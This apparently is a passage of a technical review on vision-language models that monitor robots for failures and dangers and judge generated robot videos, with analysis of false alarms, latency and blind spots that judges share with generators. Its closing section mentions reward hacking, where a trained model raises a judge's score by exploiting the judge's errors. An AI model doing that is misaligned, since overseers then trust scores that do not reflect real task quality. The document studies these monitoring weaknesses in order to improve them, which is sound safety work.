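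Putting the outcome first makes sense for deciding whether a world model can replace real tests, but it means a false contact may barely lower the score. If a cup jumps into the gripper in the generated video, the rollout loses only one point when the real robot also picked up the cup. When the real robot missed it, the same false contact makes the outcome wrong, and the rollout gets 0 or 1. The scorers could tell the two cases apart because they knew what the real robot had done. A developer who uses a world model to avoid real tests doesn't know this, so the judge has to detect the false contact from the video alone.

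## Failures and unsafe situations in real robot video

A VLM that monitors a real robot may have to detect that the robot has failed at its task, warn of harm before it happens, or recognise that an action is dangerous, and each of these requires different abilities.

If the robot was supposed to put the red cup on the shelf and the cup is on the floor, a VLM can recognise the failure without predicting anything. Warning of an accident before it happens requires physical prediction. For example, when a robot and a pedestrian are on course to collide, the VLM has to estimate where both will be in two seconds and whether the robot can still brake.

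Recognizing that an action is dangerous depends more on general knowledge. A robot that passes someone a knife blade first may move smoothly, and usually nobody gets hurt. Seeing the danger requires knowing that blades cut and that people reach for what someone hands them. If a pan's handle sticks out over the edge of the stove, seeing the danger requires both knowing that children pull on handles and predicting that the pan would then tip and spill.

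### Recognising that a task has failed

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to detect when a robot does something sensible that doesn't match its instruction, such as turning a block right instead of left. They made failure examples by pairing half of a set of recordings of successful demonstrations with a different instruction of the same type, so they did not have to film any failures.

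They started from PaliGemma 2, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, which receives several frames of the video as one combined image. After fine-tuning it to answer "success" or "fail", they attached three small classifiers to different layers of its language model. The final verdict is a majority vote in which each classifier's answer counts once and the VLM's own answer counts twice, so the VLM's answer stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it.

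The published scores measure how well each model detects success, so they don't directly show how many failures it caught. The table gives the rates for failures, calculated from those scores. All models had two camera views.

| Judge | Simulated video: mismatches caught | Simulated video: false alarms | Real video: mismatches caught | Real video: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 58% | 95% | 79% |
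| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47% | 10% | 91% | 40% |
| I-FailSense | 84% | 8% | 79% | 30% |

In simulation, I-FailSense was clearly the best, with an accuracy of 88%, or 91% when it had only the outside camera. On real video, its accuracy was 62%, which rose to 74% after Grislain and colleagues retrained the three classifiers on real recordings. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no special training, reached 75%.

Qwen2.5-VL's response bias also reversed between simulated and real videos. About half of each set were mismatches, but it flagged 28% of the simulated videos and 65% of the real ones. A developer who chose an alarm threshold in a simulator could therefore get a very different number of alarms on a real robot.

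The real videos contained no drops, slips or collisions, because they all showed successful demonstrations. I-FailSense detected 89% of 400 simulated failures, which were mostly physical ones like these, such as a knife slipping out of the gripper. A model trained on such failures detected 70%. But this test contained no successful attempts, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have scored 100%.

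Newer models can monitor a task while it is under way. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM that plans a robot's steps and checks its progress. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model now checks for spills, slips and misalignments in continuous video instead of snapshots. It correctly identified which fifth of a task a frame came from 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It also found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is precise enough to decide when to start the next step, but not always to prevent a spill, because a cup can overflow in less than a second.

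### Reading failure from the robot's own policy

A monitor can use a robot model's internal state instead of watching the video from outside. Many robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that turns the VLA's internal vectors at each step into a failure score. The researchers trained it on rollouts labeled only as successes or failures, with no labels for when things went wrong.

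The score needs an alarm threshold, which SAFE sets by a method called conformal prediction. The idea is to observe how high the score climbs in runs that go well, and to put the threshold above nearly all of them. Suppose a developer has 99 successful runs. For each run, the developer notes the largest amount by which its score ever rose above the average curve, sorts the 99 amounts, and takes the 90th smallest as the margin. A new successful run is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible places in this order. The chance that it lands above the 90th amount and causes a false alarm is therefore 10%. SAFE uses a version in which the margin also varies over the course of the run:

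$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t$$

Here δ is the threshold at time t, μ is the average score of successful runs at that time, and h is the margin. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that the new run comes from the same mix of conditions as the 99. The 10% covers the whole run rather than a single check.

That assumption often fails when a robot gets a new task. The researchers set the thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones, and SAFE exceeded the chosen false-alarm limit in three of five test settings. The scores were also less informative on unfamiliar tasks. In simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.78. On a real robot arm, with 13 tasks such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, no method exceeded 0.64. If the scores follow bell curves, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.64 catches about 22% of failures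 at a 10% false-alarm rate.

SAFE's main advantage over an outside VLM is speed. It adds less than a millisecond to each step because the VLA has already computed the vectors. It can also detect signs of trouble, such as unstable movements after a missed insertion. But it needs access to the policy's internals and runs of that policy to train on, while an outside VLM works with any robot.

The two monitors might also miss different failures. A policy that has mistaken one cup for another may behave exactly as it does in a successful run, which would leave SAFE little to detect. An outside VLM could compare the cup with the instruction. The published results don't show which monitor is better overall, because *SAFE* and Grislain and colleagues tested on failures from different robots and used different measures. *SAFE* left large VLMs out of its comparison on the grounds that they were too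 slow.

### Warning before a collision

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether VLMs can warn a moving robot of unsafe situations in time. It used 25 recordings from three sources: HuRoN (robots among people indoors), PAL Robotics (an indoor robot called TIAGo) and CrowdBot (a robot in outdoor crowds). The VLMs were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no extra training.

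For each of 34,912 frames, a VLM received between 2 and 32 recent frames and chose one of three classes:

| Class | Description in the prompt | Distance to the nearest person or obstacle | Share of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enough free space, no need to slow down | Over 0.8 to 1.2 metres | 71.6% |
| Potentially unsafe | May become unsafe soon if the robot keeps moving | In between | 24.3% |
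| Unsafe | Contact, extreme closeness or an unavoidable collision | Under 0.35 to 0.6 metres | 4.1% |

The exact distances depended on the dataset, and in HuRoN, signals from the robot's bumper also counted.

The highest accuracy was 73.4%, from Qwen2.5-VL. A monitor that answered "safe" every time would have scored 71.6%. No model in any setting recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419.

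That last figure may understate the models' ability. The prompt did not include the distances, and a VLM could reasonably call a pedestrian half a metre away "potentially unsafe" instead of "unsafe". A monitor that did so on every unsafe frame would score 0% on this measure even though it raised an alarm each time.

Farooq and colleagues therefore also looked at the 86 unsafe events in the recordings and counted a "potentially unsafe" verdict as a warning. To be useful, a warning has to leave enough time to stop:

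$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + \frac{v}{a} + T_{\text{margin}}$$

Here v is the robot's speed and a is how quickly it brakes. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs one second to stop. With half a second each for reaction and margin, the warning must come at least two seconds before the event. The researchers counted a warning as actionable if it came no more than a few seconds before that deadline. With the longest allowance, five seconds, this robot's warning would have to come two to seven seconds before the event.

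The table shows how many events had each outcome under that allowance. "Sensors" means the VLM also received the robot's speed and the distances its laser scanner (LiDAR) measured.

| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 frames and sensors | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
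| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 frames and sensors | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

InternVL warned of up to 84 of the 86 events (97.7%), but at most 22.1% of events got an actionable warning. The 97.7% is also less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that always warned would reach 100%. With six frames, InternVL classified only 54.3% of all frames correctly. Even if it misclassified every frame that wasn't safe, it must also have flagged at least 24% of the safe frames, so some of its warnings probably came before an unsafe event by luck.

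A warning that came too early may still have been correct. In a crowd, people can be within a metre of the robot for half a minute before one of them steps in front of it. "Potentially unsafe" is correct that whole time. The robot can't use that label to decide when to brake, but it could be a good reason to drive slowly.

Farooq and colleagues also checked whether the models were more confident when they were right. Qwen2.5-VL tended to be, with a correlation of about 0.3 when it had only video. Some of that correlation may come from high confidence on easy safe scenes rather than doubt about dangerous ones. InternVL, which gave the most actionable warnings, was more confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of around -0.5 when it had 26 or more frames and no sensor data. A system that asked for help only when InternVL was unsure would often ask about the wrong cases.

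All three models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do much better. The researchers derived the correct answers for the PAL Robotics recordings from the robot's laser scanner, so a short program that applies the same limits to the scanner's readings would get every frame right without a VLM. A VLM is more useful for dangers that a distance sensor can't measure.

### Knowing what is dangerous

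Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognize such dangers. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built ASIMOV-2.0 from injury reports collected by American hospitals. One report describes a three-year-old boy with a pill in his mouth from a grandmother's pill case. A model has to name the most likely injury, judge its severity, and say whether a proposed action would make things better or worse.

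For the video part, the researchers turned such reports into 287 clips of five to ten seconds, in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. They made the clips with the video generator Veo 3 to avoid filming real accidents, and removed clips that broke the laws of physics. Five people marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. The researchers kept only clips where these times had a standard deviation below one second.

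Models did much better with text than with video. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right type of injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. On video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude's was 27 points lower, while Gemini's drop was smaller. The models evidently had extensive knowledge of injuries but often failed to recognise danger in video.

On timing, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips. This is respectable given how much people disagreed with each other, but it doesn't show that Gemini would have stepped in on time. Gemini was asked when someone could last have prevented the injury, and because it had the whole clip, it could have worked backwards from the accident. A robot has to decide before it knows what will happen. The half-second window also extends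 in both directions, so an answer 0.4 seconds after the last safe moment counts as correct.

Newer models have improved on these tests. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's robotics models perceived injury risks more accurately than Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6% in text and 10% in video. ER 2, released three months later, did better than ER 1.6 and other leading models on a test of detecting people near the robot. Hansen and Xu describe a demonstration in which ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

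ER 2 was released with a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These skills matter for the knife and the pan because the safest time to prevent such an accident is before the robot moves.

Google DeepMind warns users in its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage.

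### How quickly a monitor has to answer

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.4 metres per second. A VLM that takes one frame per second waits an average of half a second for its next frame, and it may need another second to answer. By then the person is 2.1 metres closer, and the robot has not started braking. To stop the robot before the person is within 0.6 metres, the VLM would have to react when the person is more than 2.7 metres away, a distance that counts as safe in all three of Farooq and colleagues' datasets. If a faster model cut the total delay to half a second, the person would come only 0.7 metres closer.

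Some events are too fast for any VLM to react to. A cup that falls off an 80-centimetre table hits the floor after 0.4 seconds, so the monitor has to raise an alert when the robot puts the cup on the edge, before it starts to tip.

Robot developers therefore combine several layers of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which a model reasons about whether an action is safe, while separate low-level systems handle tasks such as avoiding collisions. The low-level systems can react to a distance or a force without interpreting the scene. A VLM is better suited to dangers that last. For example, a pan handle may stick out over the edge for ten minutes, so checking every ten seconds would be enough.

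Most tests of VLMs ignore how long the model takes to answer. Farooq and colleagues used recordings, so a slow answer had no effect beyond the reaction time they assumed. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists a benchmark called RT-Safe, in which the world keeps moving while the model computes its answer. It runs in simulation, but it is closer to what a robot would face.

### Why most alarms would be false

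Even a fast monitor has to cope with the fact that accidents are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is unsafe and a monitor catches 90% of the unsafe ones. For its false-alarm rate, take 8.4%, the lowest of RoboProbe's five rates on real demonstrations. In 100,000 episodes:

| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 90 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 8,392 |
| Total | 100,000 | 8,482 |

Only 90 of the 8,482 alarms are right, or about 1%. In general, if p is the share of unsafe episodes, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

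$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

Even if the monitor caught every unsafe episode, only 1.2% of its alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.4% to 0.09%.

False alarms are even more of a problem for a monitor that gives many verdicts per episode. If it checks a one-minute episode every second and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 6% of safe episodes will trigger at least one, assuming the checks are independent. Developers should measure false alarms per episode or per hour of work, as conformal prediction does when its guarantee covers a whole run.

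### Making an unreliable alarm useful

One remedy is to have a second monitor check every alarm. If it confirmed 80% of the real dangers and only 5% of the false alarms, 72 real alarms and 420 false ones would remain of the original 8,482, so about 15% would be real. However, the second check would miss 18 dangers that the first monitor caught, and it would lengthen the delay.

This calculation assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are independent. A similar VLM given the same frames may well misread the same shadow or awkward camera angle. If the second monitor confirmed half of the false alarms, fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second check will help more if it uses different evidence, such as a force sensor, another camera or the policy's internal vectors.

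A simple detector can also run first and switch on the VLM only when a person is near or the robot is holding something sharp. Unsafe episodes will then be more common among those the VLM judges. If one in 20 of those episodes is unsafe, 36% of the same VLM's alarms will be right. However, any danger the detector misses will go unchecked.

An alarm that is right about 1% of the time, with about 93 false alarms for each real one, can still be worth acting on if stopping does little harm. If a stop reliably prevents the accident, stopping is worthwhile whenever the accident would do more than 93 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. For a ten-second pause, the accident only has to be worse than losing about 16 minutes of work. A burn or a cut is far worse than that, so a kitchen robot should probably pause. On a fast production line, a robot that stops may hold up many other machines,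 and its owner may soon turn the monitor off.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A humanoid may fall over if it freezes mid-step, and a robot that halts while holding a pan of hot oil above a child prolongs the danger. The safe response may be to slow down, put the object down or back away. Choosing among these again requires predicting the physical outcome, so developers may prefer to define a safe response for each task in advance.

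A person can review doubtful cases. If each of the 8,482 alarms takes 30 seconds to review, finding 90 unsafe episodes takes 71 hours. A company with many robots might accept this, although reviewers who see 93 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. The robot must also be able to wait for an answer, as it can when deciding whether to pick up a knife but not when a pedestrian is approaching.

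A developer might save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases in which the VLM is unsure. This works only if the VLM's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, and InternVL's often rose. Before building such a system, the developer should check how the VLM's confidence behaves on recordings from their own robot, including real accidents or near misses.

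## Whether judges and generators share blind spots

A judge can be right about most clips and still pass the errors that a particular generator makes most often. There is a simple argument for expecting this:

1. VLMs and video generators learn from similar web video, often with related encoders.
2. Both learn how things look better than how things interact.
3. VLMs therefore tend to miss the types of violation that generators tend to produce.

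If judges and generators share blind spots, a VLM may accept a generated video in which a cup slides before the gripper reaches it, because neither the VLM nor the generator has learned that contact has to come first.

### Matched weaknesses and general weakness

Suppose a generator produces violation type k in a share g of its clips, and the judge misses a share m of those violations. The expected number of undetected violations per clip is

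$$U = \sum_k g_k m_k$$

With K types of violation, this is the same as

$$U = K\left[\bar{g}\,\bar{m} + \mathrm{cov}(g, m)\right]$$

The barred letters are averages over the types. The covariance is positive if the judge and generator share a blind spot, meaning that the judge tends to miss the types the generator produces most, and negative if the judge tends to catch those types.

For example, say a generator breaks the contact rule in 40% of its clips and object persistence in 10%. Four judges could check its output:

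| Judge | Contact violations missed | Persistence violations missed | Undetected per 100 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the generator | 60% | 20% | 26 |
| Equally good at both | 40% | 40% | 20 |
| Opposite weakness | 20% | 60% | 14 |
| Weak at both | 60% | 60% | 30 |

The first three judges have the same average miss rate, so they differ only in the covariance. The last judge lets the most violations through, but it shares no blind spot with the generator. A developer could fix the first judge's problem by adding another judge that is good at contact, while the last judge needs to improve at everything. Low scores for both VLMs and generators therefore don't show that they share blind spots. To show that, the scores have to rise and fall together across types of violation.

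### Whether they learn from the same material

The overlap in training data is hard to check because companies disclose little about how they train their proprietary models. Contrary to the argument above, *UniVBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, holds that VLM judges should not favour the generators they evaluate, because the two kinds of model differ significantly in architecture and training data.

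Shared parts can give VLMs similar preferences. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to two of its successors, one of which reuses its projector and some of its training data. Four models built on Qwen also tended to favour each other. But these models are all VLMs doing the same task, and a VLM has less in common with a video generator.

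A judge and a generator trained on the same videos could still have different blind spots. Most web video is real footage, in which cups never move by themselves, so a model trained on it could recognize that motion as unusual. Shared training data seems more worrying where real footage is uninformative. For example, a hand often hides the moment it touches an object, so neither model can learn much about the contact from that footage.

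### Whether both learn appearance better than interaction

Thozhiyoor and colleagues provide some evidence about generators. They scored six generators on Principia, their test of relations between two moving objects. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality, but their Principia averages ranged from 0.15 for the smaller Cosmos 2.5 to 0.42 for the larger Wan 2.2. Scores on the two tests aren't comparable with each other, but the Principia scores show that generators with about the same visual quality can differ almost threefold in how well they preserve these relations.

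Robot clips fit the premise less well. In RP-Bench, Yang and colleagues' set of generated robot clips, annotators found that a rigid part of the robot changed shape in 75% of the clips they labelled for this. They found a penetration in only 20%. Keeping a robot arm the same shape is mostly a matter of appearance, and the generators were bad at it. (The rates aren't quite comparable, since the robot is usually visible throughout and a penetration requires two objects to meet.)

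The evidence on VLMs is also mixed. All three VLMs that Yang and colleagues tested did best on persistence and worst on solidity, as the premise predicts. In a *UniVBench* example that also fits, a judge noticed that a generated cucumber was too smooth but missed that the cutting direction didn't match the slices on the board. But Gemini 4 Argon was no better at detecting a deformed robot than a false contact, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was slightly worse on deformed objects than on contact. The size and duration of a violation may matter more than whether it concerns appearance or interaction.

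### Eight relations in Principia

In Principia, Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested six generators and four VLMs on the same eight physical relations, so the two groups' weaknesses can be compared directly. The table shows the published scores averaged over the models.

| Relation | Generators' score | Rank | VLMs' share of correct verdicts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational inertia | 0.478 | 1 | 0.459 | 8 |
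| Friction | 0.442 | 2 | 0.612 | 2 |
| Pendulums | 0.391 | 3 | 0.570 | 3 |
| Gravity | 0.387 | 4 | 0.567 | 4 |
| Bounces | 0.312 | 5 | 0.520 | 6 |
| Springs | 0.188 | 6 | 0.715 | 1 |
| Projectiles | 0.110 | 7 | 0.562 | 5 |
| Momentum | 0.038 | 8 | 0.488 | 7 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 80, which gives a rank correlation of 1 - 480/504, or 0.05. Overall, the relations that generators get wrong are not the ones VLMs judge badly. Both do badly on momentum, but generators also do badly on springs, which VLMs judge well.

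Springs and rotational inertia account for 74 of the 80. Without them, the correlation would be 0.94, but this is weak evidence for shared blind spots because there are 28 ways to drop two of the eight relations. Even if the two orders were unrelated, the chance that dropping some pair would give a correlation of at least 0.94 could be as high as 23%.

There are reasons to treat both exceptions as special, but reasons found after looking at the results are weak grounds for dropping a quarter of the data. A single frame can be enough to judge a spring. In the inertia test, the two cylinders arrive so close together that a VLM can easily miss the difference. For the same reason, a generator that ignored inertia and had both cylinders arrive together would still score 0.93. The generators averaged far less, so they had other problems.

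Another problem with the comparison is that projectiles and momentum are scored differently from the other relations, by the share of scenes in which the right object goes further. A random order would be right about half the time, so scores of 0.110 and 0.038 probably mean that many videos failed in a more basic way, such as a block not moving when the ball hit it. A VLM might easily notice such failures.

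More importantly, the VLMs judged real recordings and simulated videos, not the generators' videos, and their scores combine misses with false alarms, so the scores can't be used as m in the formula. With only eight relations, a rank correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about -0.7 to 0.7.

### Five types of violation in robot clips

RP-Bench avoids the mismatch between videos because the human labels and the VLM's scores come from the same clips. The table leaves out the real recordings.

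| Violation | Share of generated clips | AUROC of Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Robot deformation | 75% | 0.776 |
| Contact | 41% | 0.780 |
| Object deformation | 36% | 0.831 |
| Persistence | 24% | 0.912 |
| Solidity | 20% | 0.759 |

In the first four rows, the more common a violation is, the harder it is for Gemini to detect, as the argument predicts. Solidity is the least common and the hardest, which lowers the rank correlation between frequency and difficulty from 1 to 0. This is weak evidence either way, because the result depends so much on one row and because, with only five types, only a perfect correlation would be statistically significant.

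If Gemini's scores follow bell curves and its threshold gives 10% false alarms for each type of violation, it misses between 26% (persistence) and 61% (solidity) of violations. The formula for U then gives about 103 undetected violations per 100 clips, counting each type at most once per clip. With zero covariance, it would give 98. The overlap between what Gemini misses and what the generators get wrong therefore adds about 5%, mainly because robot deformation is very common and fairly hard to detect.

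Pairing the same frequencies and miss rates differently would give between 86 and 107 undetected violations, so the actual figure is near the top of the range. But halving all the miss rates would prevent about 52 of the 103. In these clips, Gemini's general weakness does much more damage than any blind spot it shares with the generators. (This calculation is rough for robot deformation, where the AUROC is an average over separate parts of the robot and the frequency counts clips with any deformed part.)

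The pattern also differs between generators. The rank correlation is -0.1 for each of the three world models built for robotics, 0.5 for Wan 2.2 and 0.8 for HunyuanVideo 1.5.

Comparing types of violation can also hide an overlap, within one type, between the errors generators make and the ones judges miss. Gemini's AUROC for penetration was 0.832 on clips from HunyuanVideo, 22% of which contained a penetration, but only 0.562 on clips from Cosmos 2.5, 11% of which did. The Cosmos figure is based on 15 violating clips, so it could be partly luck. It could also be that as generators improve, they stop making obvious penetrations before subtle ones. The remaining errors would then be the ones judges miss, even if generators and judges shared no training data.

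Results on general video are a counterexample to the argument. In Chinchure and colleagues' generated clips, the most common errors were departures from the prompt, followed by physical violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 20.8% of the departures and 14.4% of the physical violations, but no more than 11.1% of any other type. The labels include only errors that a person noticed. If generators often make errors that both people and VLMs overlook, those errors would not appear in this comparison or the one from RP-Bench.

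### Judges and generators from the same company

If shared training causes shared blind spots, they should be most noticeable when a VLM and a generator come from the same company. Google makes Gemini and Veo, and Alibaba makes Qwen and Wan. A test could have both companies' VLMs judge clips from both generators, with human labels for the violations. If the blind spots are shared, each VLM should miss more violations in its own company's clips than the other VLM misses in the same clips, after adjusting for how readily each flags videos in general. Nvidia's Cosmos models would also suit this test, because they include generators and a VLM for physical reasoning.

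*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design, but it asked VLMs whether a video was real or generated rather than whether it obeyed physics. Its videos imitate ASMR clips, which show close-ups of actions such as slicing, tapping and brushing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on balanced sets, where guessing gets 50%.

| | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.2 | Open-Sora 2 | HunyuanVideo |
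|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.3 | 86.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.9 | 57.7 | 65.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 57.8 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 56.5 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 48.2 |

Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be biased towards Veo because they belong to the same family. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on Veo, but so did people and GPT-5, so Veo's videos may simply be more realistic. Gemini 3 Pro did better on Veo than on Wan or Open-Sora, but its row in the results table may contain an error. Its published F1 score for Veo is the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's and far too low for an accuracy of 77.9%. Both Qwen models did slightly worse on Wan than on Veo, which is consistent with a family bias, but they did better on Wan than on Open-Sora. Differences of two or three points could easily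 be due to chance.

The error counts from Chinchure and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported fewer errors in Veo 3's videos than in Seedance's or LTX-2's, but so did the human annotators, who marked 507 errors for Veo 3, 517 for Seedance and 580 for LTX-2.

Principia allows another check, since it includes two generators from Google (Veo 3.1 and Omni), two versions of Wan, two Gemini models and two Qwen models. These are the rank correlations between the generators' and the VLMs' scores on the eight relations:

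| | Google's generators | Alibaba's generators |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | -0.19 | -0.24 |
| Qwen | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A family effect would make the correlations higher for judges and generators from the same company (top left and bottom right). Gemini's and Qwen's correlations are both slightly higher for Google's generators than for Alibaba's. With only eight relations, differences this small are not meaningful, and there is no sign of a family effect.

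### Judges that prefer their own work

A judge might also favour its own model's output without missing any particular type of error. Researchers call this self-preference. It is hard to measure because a good model may deserve the high ratings it gives its own output, so researchers usually compare those ratings with other judges' ratings.

Koyama and colleagues tested whether VLMs favor their own image captions. After adjusting for how high each VLM's scores were in general, they measured how many standard deviations a VLM's score for its own captions was above the average score those captions got from all 12 VLMs. The result was positive for all 12, ranging from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3. The measure shows how unusual a VLM's score for its own captions is, but not how many points the bias adds. If the other VLMs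 gave very similar scores, a tiny bias could produce a large value.

In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), models judged videos that AI agents had made by writing code. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated videos by its own agent 0.16 points higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own 0.20 points higher. Gemini 4 Argon showed no clear preference for itself, but it rated videos by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 0.17 points higher than the other judges did. A judge can evidently favor another company's model as much as other judges favor themselves. Leaving out each model's ratings of its own videos changed only the last two places in the ranking.

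Gemini and GPT-4o did not favour edited images from their own developers' models. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, used image models to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to driving scenes, then had three VLMs judge the realism. Gemini was stricter with images from Google's model, while GPT-4o was neutral towards those from OpenAI's.

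Studies of text also disagree. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, and finds self-preference in most cases. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges favour other models from their own family, but Llama 3 8B marks its own answers down. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them.

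One explanation for self-preference in text is that language models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and a model's own text usually is. This explanation may not apply to video, because a VLM normally estimates the probability of the words in its answer, not the probability of the video.

### Whether several judges help

Using more than one VLM helps only to the extent that they miss different violations. If two judges each miss a share m of the violations, the share that both miss is

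$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

where φ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each judge misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 16% of the violations. If φ is 0.5, they both miss 28%, and if φ is 1, the second judge adds nothing. Flagging a clip whenever either judge does will also usually raise the number of false alarms.

VLMs from different companies seem to have similar weaknesses. Solidity was the hardest type for all three in the robot clips. Of the 16 lists of criteria that Cao and colleagues developed for different judges, 15 covered trajectories and 15 covered rigidity, but only five covered deformation and two covered buoyancy. But a criterion could be missing because the 200 videos contained few such errors, rather than because the judge couldn't detect them. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026)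 deliberately damaged both generated images and answers about images. VLM judges sometimes missed more than half of the damaged versions, and had particular trouble with fine details of composition and spatial arrangement.

Some errors are hard for anyone to notice, so similar weaknesses don't have to come from similar training. In Chinchure and colleagues' results, the six types of error have the same order of difficulty for people and for Qwen3-VL when the model looks for one type at a time. Both were best at finding departures from the prompt and worst at finding things that appear or disappear.

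Agreement between VLMs is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *VideoVerse* (2025), four open VLMs ranked video generators much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and Gemini agreed with people on about 93% of questions, so the VLMs' agreement probably reflects real quality. But in a case study in *WorldJen* (2026), the VLM judges got the ranking for consistent inertia backwards on one prompt. A developer who saw only that the judges agreed would not know which case applied.

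A panel can also do worse than its best member. *VGI-Bench* (2026) ran the same evaluation of generated videos with four VLMs and compared the results with human judgments. The AUROC was 0.803 with Gemini 3 Flash, 0.690 with GPT-5-mini, 0.624 with Qwen3.6-Plus and 0.478 with Claude Haiku 4.5. A simple majority vote among these four could easily do worse than Gemini alone.

Koyama and colleagues built a panel of five VLMs and learned how much weight to give each one. This nearly removed self-preference. When no human captions were available for comparison, InternVL2.5's captions scored 3.03 with InternVL2.5 as the judge and 0.34 with the panel. But the panel agreed with human ratings only slightly better than GPT-4o did on one dataset, and slightly worse on another, so removing self-preference doesn't necessarily help a judge catch more errors.

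Adding a judge that uses different evidence looks more promising than adding a second VLM. Yang and colleagues' contact check, for example, used tracking alongside Gemini. To test whether a second VLM would help as much, a developer could have both VLMs judge a few hundred of the generator's clips that people have labelled, and count the violations that both miss.

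## Using the judge's verdict to train or filter a generator

A judge's misses do more harm when a developer uses its verdicts to train a model. The developer can filter, keeping only the videos the judge passes and training a generator or robot on those, or can train the generator or robot policy directly to raise the judge's score. Either way, the trained model can inherit the judge's blind spots. Direct training also risks reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

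### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a generator makes 100 videos. In 20 of them a cup vanishes, and the judge flags 90% of these. In another 20 a cup slides before the gripper touches it, and the judge flags only 10% of these. The other 60 obey physics, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of them.

| | Made | Removed | Kept | Share of the kept videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup vanishes | 20 | 18 | 2 | 3% |
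| Cup slides early | 20 | 2 | 18 | 24% |
| Sound | 60 | 6 | 54 | 73% |
| Total | 100 | 26 | 74 | 100% |

Filtering lowers the error rate from 40% to 27%, but 18 of the 20 remaining violations are early slides, which rise from 20% of the videos to 24%. Any type of violation makes up a larger share of the videos after filtering if the judge flags it less often than it flags videos overall (here, 26% of the time).

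More rounds of filtering would barely help. If the developer retrained the generator on the 74 videos and its new output had the same mix as those videos, a second round would lower the error rate to about 25%, and further rounds would leave it there. The judge flags early slides exactly as often as physically correct videos, so it can't separate them.

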